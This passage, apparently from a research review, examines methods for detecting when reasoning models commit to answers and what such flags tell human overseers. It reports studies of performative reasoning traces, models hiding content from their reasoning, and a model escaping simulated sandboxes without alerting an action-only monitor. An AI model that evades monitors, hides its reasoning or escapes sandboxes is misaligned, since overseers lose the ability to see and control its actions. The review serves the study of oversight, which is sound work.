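In one of their examples, Darrell and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and Qwen3-32B has to find Allen's age in ten years. Its forced answers after 0, 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens were 99, 99, 112, 119 and 109. The correct answer is 109, and later forced answers agreed with it, so a rule that stops at 256 tokens gets the question wrong by returning 112.

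They used Learn-then-Test to certify that a fixed token limit and their small classifier would each lose at most 5% of questions. On free-form maths with Qwen3 models, the classifier's token savings were 10 to 17 points higher than the fixed limit's, but it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 2.9 points. On MMLU-Pro, its savings were 4 to 14 points lower than the fixed limit's. A rule based on agreement alone saved fewer tokens than the fixed limit in 14 of 15 settings, which is consistent with the failure of agreement rules at Mo and colleagues' preset gates.

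### Questions that have no answer

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, try to stop traces on questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Every 250 tokens, they decide whether to stop based on the number of phrases such as "impossible to determine" per token of the trace so far. They count it as an error to stop a trace on an answerable question.

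Like Dubey's monitor, their main rule takes its threshold from the highest score in each calibration trace, here n traces on answerable questions. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these maxima, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 100 calibration traces and α = 0.05, k is 96, so four traces exceed the threshold, the same number conformal risk control allows. A second rule treats the phrases as random arrivals, but its error limit is only approximate.

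Averaged over 12 models, the main rule stopped 49% to 75% of traces on unanswerable questions, depending on the problem set, and saved 41% to 70% of their tokens. It wrongly stopped 2.6% to 5.5% of traces on answerable questions. An alarm from this monitor means the model probably can't resolve the question, which is nearly the opposite of committing to an answer.

### Predicting the final answer

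Of the four, *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring commitment. One of its activation probes estimates the probability f that the current answer matches the answer the model gives after its full reasoning trace. Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained the probe on DeepSeek-R1 traces for 500 hard maths and science questions, calibrated it on 450 and tested it on 50. Across three models with 32 or 70 billion parameters, probes of this kind saved up to 60% of the reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy. On three other benchmarks, they saved at most 20%, and on MATH-500 the method only matched a fixed token limit.

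They apply Learn-then-Test to the following loss:

loss = 1 − f if the two answers match, and f if they differ.

This measures the probe's prediction error, which differs from the share of stops on an answer that later changes. If every stop comes at f = 0.9 and 10% of the answers differ from the final one, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Their binomial p-value is also designed for losses of 0 or 1. For losses in between, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a more conservative formula.

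Even a loss that only compared the two answers would miss some false alarms. In one trace, the probe's probability was 0.72 at step 38, when the model first reached the correct answer, 63. The probability fell to 0.48 after the model began to recheck its work, then rose to 0.99 at step 41. If the forced answer changed during the recheck, an alarm at step 38 was false, but the label for that step is the same whether or not the answer changed.

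Another probe predicts whether the current answer is correct. It was overconfident, partly because the model could never solve some of the test questions. The probe that predicts whether the current answer matches the final one doesn't have this problem, since a wrong answer can also be final.

All four guarantees permit some stops before the model has committed:

| Study | What the guarantee limits | A stop before commitment that it permits |
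|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Stops on a wrong answer, and giving up on solvable questions | A correct answer that the model would later abandon |
| Dong and colleagues | Correct answers lost by stopping | Any answer, if the model would have finished with a wrong one |
| Xie and colleagues | Stops on answerable questions | Any stop on an unanswerable question |
| Wu and colleagues | Prediction error of the probe | The final answer, before the model leaves it and returns |

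The gap can be large. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, each model got between 18% and 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong after full reasoning. A rule can stop at any point on those questions without incurring a loss, even while the answer is still changing.

### Stopping well without detecting commitment

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compare two probabilities at the same point in a trace. S is the probability that a forced answer is correct now, and V is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. They call S the "commitment", although it does not measure whether the answer will change.

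Stopping changes expected accuracy by S − V. Suppose V is 50% in two traces, while S is 75% in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping raises expected accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first and lowers it by 25 points in the second. A probe that predicts only final correctness would give 50% for both.

If the model has committed, the forced answer is the final answer, so S equals V and stopping saves tokens without affecting accuracy. Early exit can therefore improve accuracy only where the model hasn't committed. But S can also equal V without commitment. If a model is guessing between two options now and would guess afresh at the end, it has a 50% chance of being right either way. Stopping it doesn't change average accuracy, but in half of such traces the final answer would have differed from the forced one. So a rule can pass a test based on average accuracy and still detect commitment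 poorly.

In practice, S rarely exceeds V by much. Zhou and colleagues sampled four continuations from each of 379 traces in which a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had reached a correct answer to a MATH-500 problem. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2), and in 348 of the traces all four continuations kept the correct answer. A rule that had access to the correct answers and stopped each trace at its best checkpoint would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, so the main benefit of early exit on these problems is fewer tokens.

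Accuracy among unfinished traces can fall with length even when the answers in traces that keep running improve. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the smaller model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points, while accuracy in the traces that kept running rose by 8.5 points. The first figure fell because the traces that finished early were more often correct, which left the harder problems.

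Another experiment shows that S and V can differ widely. At 90 of the points with a correct answer, the researchers inserted a sentence claiming to have found an error and giving a wrong answer. Forced answers were then correct only 32% of the time, but continuations still reached the correct answer 94% of the time. A monitor that read forced answers would have reported a change of answer, although the model nearly always recovered.

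### Calibration on one task and use on another

These guarantees require new traces to come from the same source as the calibration traces. Dong and colleagues certified rules on one benchmark and tested them on another with the same model. The share of lost questions exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 benchmark pairs for both the fixed token limit and the classifier. In the worst pair, the fixed limit lost 50.8% of the questions.

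Most failures occurred when rules were applied to a task with longer traces than the one they were calibrated on. With Qwen3-8B, rules calibrated on GSM8K lost about 22% of the questions on MATH-500. In the other direction, the rules were usually safe but saved fewer tokens. Fixed limits saved 6.7% of tokens on average, compared with 24.3% for limits calibrated on the task itself. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 pairs.

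Such changes affect some signals more than others. Xie and colleagues calibrated several signals on GSM8K and tested them on two less similar sets of maths questions. DEER's confidence measure wrongly stopped 17% and 20% of traces on answerable questions. With two 14-billion-parameter models, an activation probe wrongly stopped 31% to 41%, while the phrase-based signal stopped 3% to 6%. For the two-threshold rule of Wang and colleagues, moving from short to long traces mainly affected the lower threshold. The corrected thresholds stayed within their targets when the rule moved between AIME and GPQA-Diamond.

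### Failures hidden in the average

Like Shiryaev's limit on false alarms, a certified limit applies only to the average. If 90% of questions are easy, with a 2% error rate, and the rest are hard, with a 30% error rate, the overall rate is 4.8%.

Many traces can't produce a false alarm about commitment, because the answer never changes. In Datta and colleagues' study, the forced answer changed in only 32% of queries. At that rate, a 5% limit on false alarms across all traces would allow them in nearly 16% of the traces where the answer does change.

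Developers can certify hard questions separately, but with Learn-then-Test each group needs at least 59 calibration traces of its own. They also have to define the groups by something known before the trace starts, such as the question's subject or source.

Failures can also concentrate in a few problems. Zhou and colleagues generated eight traces for each of 367 problems, and 3.4% of the traces reached a correct answer early but finished with a wrong one, so an alarm at the early answer would have been false. For five of the problems, this happened in at least five of the eight traces.

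## What a live commitment flag tells an overseer

Calibration can limit how often a flag goes up too early, but even a correct flag shows only that the model would give the same answer if it stopped now as it would if it kept reasoning. It doesn't show how the model reached that answer, whether the answer is right, or whether the remaining text is a rationalisation. Much of the evidence on these questions also relies on the finished trace or the correct answer, neither of which a live monitor would have.

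### Activations compared with the text

An overseer who can read the trace needs to know what a flag would add. Boppana and colleagues compared their activation probe with a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace up to a given step and was asked to name the answer the text had settled on, or reply "N/A" if there wasn't one yet.

On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the best probe identified the model's final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. The text reader was much less accurate at first but caught up as the trace went on. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, both started near chance and improved gradually.

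The researchers summarised this by comparing how fast the two accuracies rose, so a value near zero means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the values were 0.435 and 0.227, so its contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker. A flag based on activations would add most on easy questions, which an overseer probably worries about least.

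Part of the gap comes from the set-up. The "N/A" option discouraged the text reader from working out the answer on its own, although it could probably have answered many recall questions without seeing the reasoning trace. The probe had no such restriction, and a probe trained on final answers can predict a likely choice before the model has committed to it.

The probe uses only the prefix, so it can give readings while the model is still reasoning. But identifying the traces in which it was at least 90% confident throughout requires the complete trace. These made up 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux. They contained about 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. Words such as "wait" are therefore weak evidence of doubt. They also didn't reliably appear near changes in the probe's confidence, so an overseer couldn't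 use them to confirm or reject a flag.

### What 61.9% alignment measures

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) compares internal commitment with the written answer across nine models and seven sets of problems. It measures internal commitment with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into next-token probabilities. A step counts as internally committed if the correct answer has a probability above 0.3, and as committed in the text if the correct answer has already appeared in the text. Alignment is the share of steps at which these two labels agree.

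Suppose in a ten-step trace the probability passes 0.3 at step 3 and stays above it, while the answer first appears in the text at step 8. The labels disagree at steps 3 to 7, so alignment is 50%. Alignment averaged 61.9% across all models and problem sets, ranging from 4.4% to 91.6%.

This requires the correct answer, so it is neither a live date nor a hindsight date of the kind used elsewhere. If a model immediately settles on a wrong answer and never mentions the right one, both labels stay negative and alignment is 100%. An overseer therefore can't use the alignment figure to learn how often a model's text lags behind its own commitment.

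Li and colleagues also report that 58.0% of 168,302 detected mismatches were "confabulated" steps, which they interpret as text written after the answer had stabilised. A step counts as confabulated if the labels disagree and the probability changes by less than 0.02. This includes steps where the text already contains the correct answer but the probability stays low. About 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the internal signal did not lead the text by two steps or more, so 58.0% is not the share of text written after an early decision.

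In a subset of 314 traces, the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step. A step that changed the answer would usually have moved the probability by more than 0.02, and so wouldn't have counted as confabulated. Li and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as evidence that the model did no real checking in those steps.

### Early commitment as a warning sign

An early flag might be more informative than a late one, because a model that has its answer before it has done any work may have taken a shortcut. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Commitment Latency*, using the first 50 test problems of GSM8K and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model solved each problem twice, once normally and once with the correct answer added to the prompt as a hint, which gave 100 traces.

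They cut each trace every 30 tokens and sampled five forced answers. If c(t) is the share that match the model's own final answer after t tokens, and T is the length of the trace, the latency is

min { t/T : c(t) ≥ 0.8 }.

The table shows how well this and three other measures separated the two conditions. The AUC here is the chance that a random trace without a hint scores higher than a random trace with one.

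| Measure | Median without hint | Median with hint | AUC | Pairs where the unhinted trace scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 0.727 | 0.032 | 0.878 | 43 of 50 |
| Average share of forced answers that didn't match | 0.657 | 0.000 | 0.904 | 45 of 50 |
| Highest c(t) minus lowest | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.926 | 44 of 50 |
| Share of the trace in which c(t) was falling | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.520 | 2 of 50 |

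The last row is a negative result. Shen and colleagues had expected honest reasoning to sometimes back away from its eventual answer, but this backtracking didn't distinguish the conditions. Five samples every 30 tokens may be too coarse to catch brief reversals. At this resolution, a lack of backtracking doesn't make a trace more suspicious.

The positive result is less surprising than it looks, because the hint stayed in the prompt when the researchers forced an answer, so the model could copy it. Early commitment shows that the answer was available, but the model may still have worked it out independently. It solved 40 of the 50 problems without a hint and 46 with one, and the separation was strongest on the 40 problems it could solve with or without a hint. Wrong hints would be a better test, because following one would show that the model relied on it.

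The latency can also be measured only in hindsight, since it depends on the final answer and the final length. Shen and colleagues propose it for audits and acknowledge that it takes too much computation to be a lightweight online monitor. They regard early commitment as grounds for suspicion rather than proof.

Even a live version would produce many false alarms if shortcuts were rare. Suppose it caught 89% of shortcut traces and wrongly flagged 11% of the others, in line with the best accuracy Shen and colleagues report for latency. If 1% of all traces used a shortcut, only about 8% of the flagged traces would have used one. Easy questions would make this worse, because models often settle on an answer to them immediately, even without a hint.

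### Commitment to an action

Timing matters more when the model is an agent whose answer is an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* follows gpt-oss-20b through a small grid world where it must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers forced the model to choose among the four moves and dated its commitment by the last-change rule.

The median commitment came 49% of the way through the trace, after an average of 6.0 switches. The change was gradual, so an overseer shouldn't picture a single moment of decision. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the final quarter. The chance that the preferred move would differ at the next reading fell from 13.3% in the first tenth to 1.9% in the last tenth.

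Among the 753 decisions with a clear written conclusion, the preference settled before that conclusion in all but one, by a median of 523 tokens. Both points can be identified only in hindsight, because each requires that no different move comes later. The lead also depends on how strictly a written conclusion is defined. The trace first mentioned a candidate move at a median of 30% of the way through, and only 37% of decisions were committed before that mention, so a careful reader might often have guessed the move well before the written conclusion.

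Live monitoring would be less certain than these dates suggest. Even when the move the model eventually chose had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance of at least one later switch. That figure excludes readings where a different move had a probability above 0.9, all of which were followed by a switch. An alarm raised at the first reading above 0.9 would probably be even less reliable, because early readings are less stable.

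### From "committed" to "rationalisation"

If the flag is correct, the answer won't change after it. The later text still isn't necessarily rationalisation, meaning an argument written to support an answer that the model reached in some other way. That text may contribute to the answer, and even text that contributes nothing may be there for some reason other than to justify it.

A check can be genuine and still leave the answer unchanged. In the lemon-tree problem, the model divided 90 by 7.5 again and got 12 again. If the second result had been different, the model might have revised its answer. Kang and colleagues found that such corrections are rare in mathematics, so much of this checking may be wasted, but that doesn't make it rationalisation. Boppana and colleagues point out that continuing to reason may be rational for a confident model if only accuracy matters. They use "performative"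 to mean a mismatch between the text and the model's apparent internal state, without implying deception.

Later text can also change a strong preference. In grid-world cases where the eventual move had a probability of at least 0.95, adding a sentence that asserted the second most probable move was correct switched the forced choice 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases across all confidence levels. The lasting effect may be smaller, since Zhou and colleagues found that a model usually recovered from an inserted error when it could continue reasoning.

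Li and colleagues tested more directly whether confabulated steps matter. Cutting a trace at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. But they chose the confabulated step at which the correct answer was most probable, which favours that cut. The advantage over cutting one or two steps away averaged 2.8 points. It was 8.0 points on a set of logical deduction puzzles but not measurable on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond.

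In a second test, replacing the text of a confabulated step with text from an unrelated trace lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points for other steps. On PrOntoQA's logic problems, however, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. The average supports the view that many of these steps are dispensable, but it would be a poor guide to any particular trace. As in the other perturbation tests, a model may seem not to need the altered text because it can copy its answer from elsewhere in the trace.

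A more basic limitation is that forced answers measure only the answer. A model asked to prove a statement may commit to "true" in its first line, but the user still needs the proof. The later text may also work out an explanation or the details of a plan. In the grid world, the share of sentences that described the environment fell from 68% before commitment to 29% after it, while the share devoted to solving the problem rose from 25% to 45%. gpt-oss-20b assigned these labels itself, and they can't show whether the solving was necessary, since a rationalisation might look the same. But the change suggests that the later text didn't simply repeat the earlier text.

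An overseer may also find the mistake in the text after a flag. In one physics problem that Li and colleagues describe, the logit lens gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps. The written calculation gave 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58, and the model wrote that its result matched none of the options. An overseer who stopped reading at the first confident signal would have missed the failed derivation.

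Models also commit to wrong answers and actions. In three grid-world decisions, the model chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. A flag would mark such a choice as settled, just as it would a good one.

### False alarms and late alarms in a review

When the flag triggers early exit, a false alarm can change the answer, while a late alarm only wastes tokens, so it makes sense to require strong evidence before stopping. If the flag instead prompts a review while the model continues reasoning, a false alarm doesn't affect the answer unless the reviewer intervenes. It still takes the reviewer's time, and may mislead a reviewer who treats the current answer as final or stops reading.

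A late alarm can be more serious in a review, because an agent may act before anyone has looked. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review, and both need to happen before the harm does. If each step of earliness costs e and each step of delay costs d, the break-even probability of commitment from the earlier stopping problem is

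e / (e + d).

The threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.1 if a late flag, rather than an early one, is nine times as bad as the alternative. A threshold tuned for early exit could therefore be much too cautious for triggering a review. The formula is only a rough guide here, since a false alarm usually leads to one unnecessary review no matter how early it comes.

Under the last-change rule, every trace with a final answer has a commitment time, so a perfect monitor would flag all of them. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this problem. Overseers need another criterion to select cases for review, such as a risky action or a commitment that is unusually early for that kind of task. The commitment flag can then help them decide when to check the model's preferred action.

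The time gained is limited. In the grid world, a median of 524 tokens remained after commitment. A rule that waited for five more readings, 20 tokens apart, would use 100 of them. If the overseer can hold the action until someone has checked it, the flag gives the reviewer a head start but isn't needed to prevent the action. If the review takes place after the trace has ended, dating the commitment in hindsight is more accurate and causes no false alarms.

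### When there is less text to read

These uses assume that the model writes out much of its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

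One of these changes is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. These times measure the difficulty of the problems, not how long the model took. The test shows that the model can solve such problems without written working, but not that it leaves out its working when it is free to write.

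Models will probably continue to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches this conclusion, though it describes its measures as imperfect proxies. It links better reasoning without text to improvements in the base model, the version before reasoning training, and to some changes in architecture.

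According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. A monitor that waits for a written answer could miss one that the model leaves out of its reasoning.

Watching only the model's actions is not a reliable substitute. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

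Forced answers and activation probes don't depend on the model stating its answer, so they could still detect commitment. But if a model can solve a problem before it writes anything, its forced answer may already be final at the first reading. CUSUM would have no earlier readings for comparison, and the flag would go up at the start of every such trace. The flag would be correct each time, but the overseer would have no earlier text showing how the model reached its answer.
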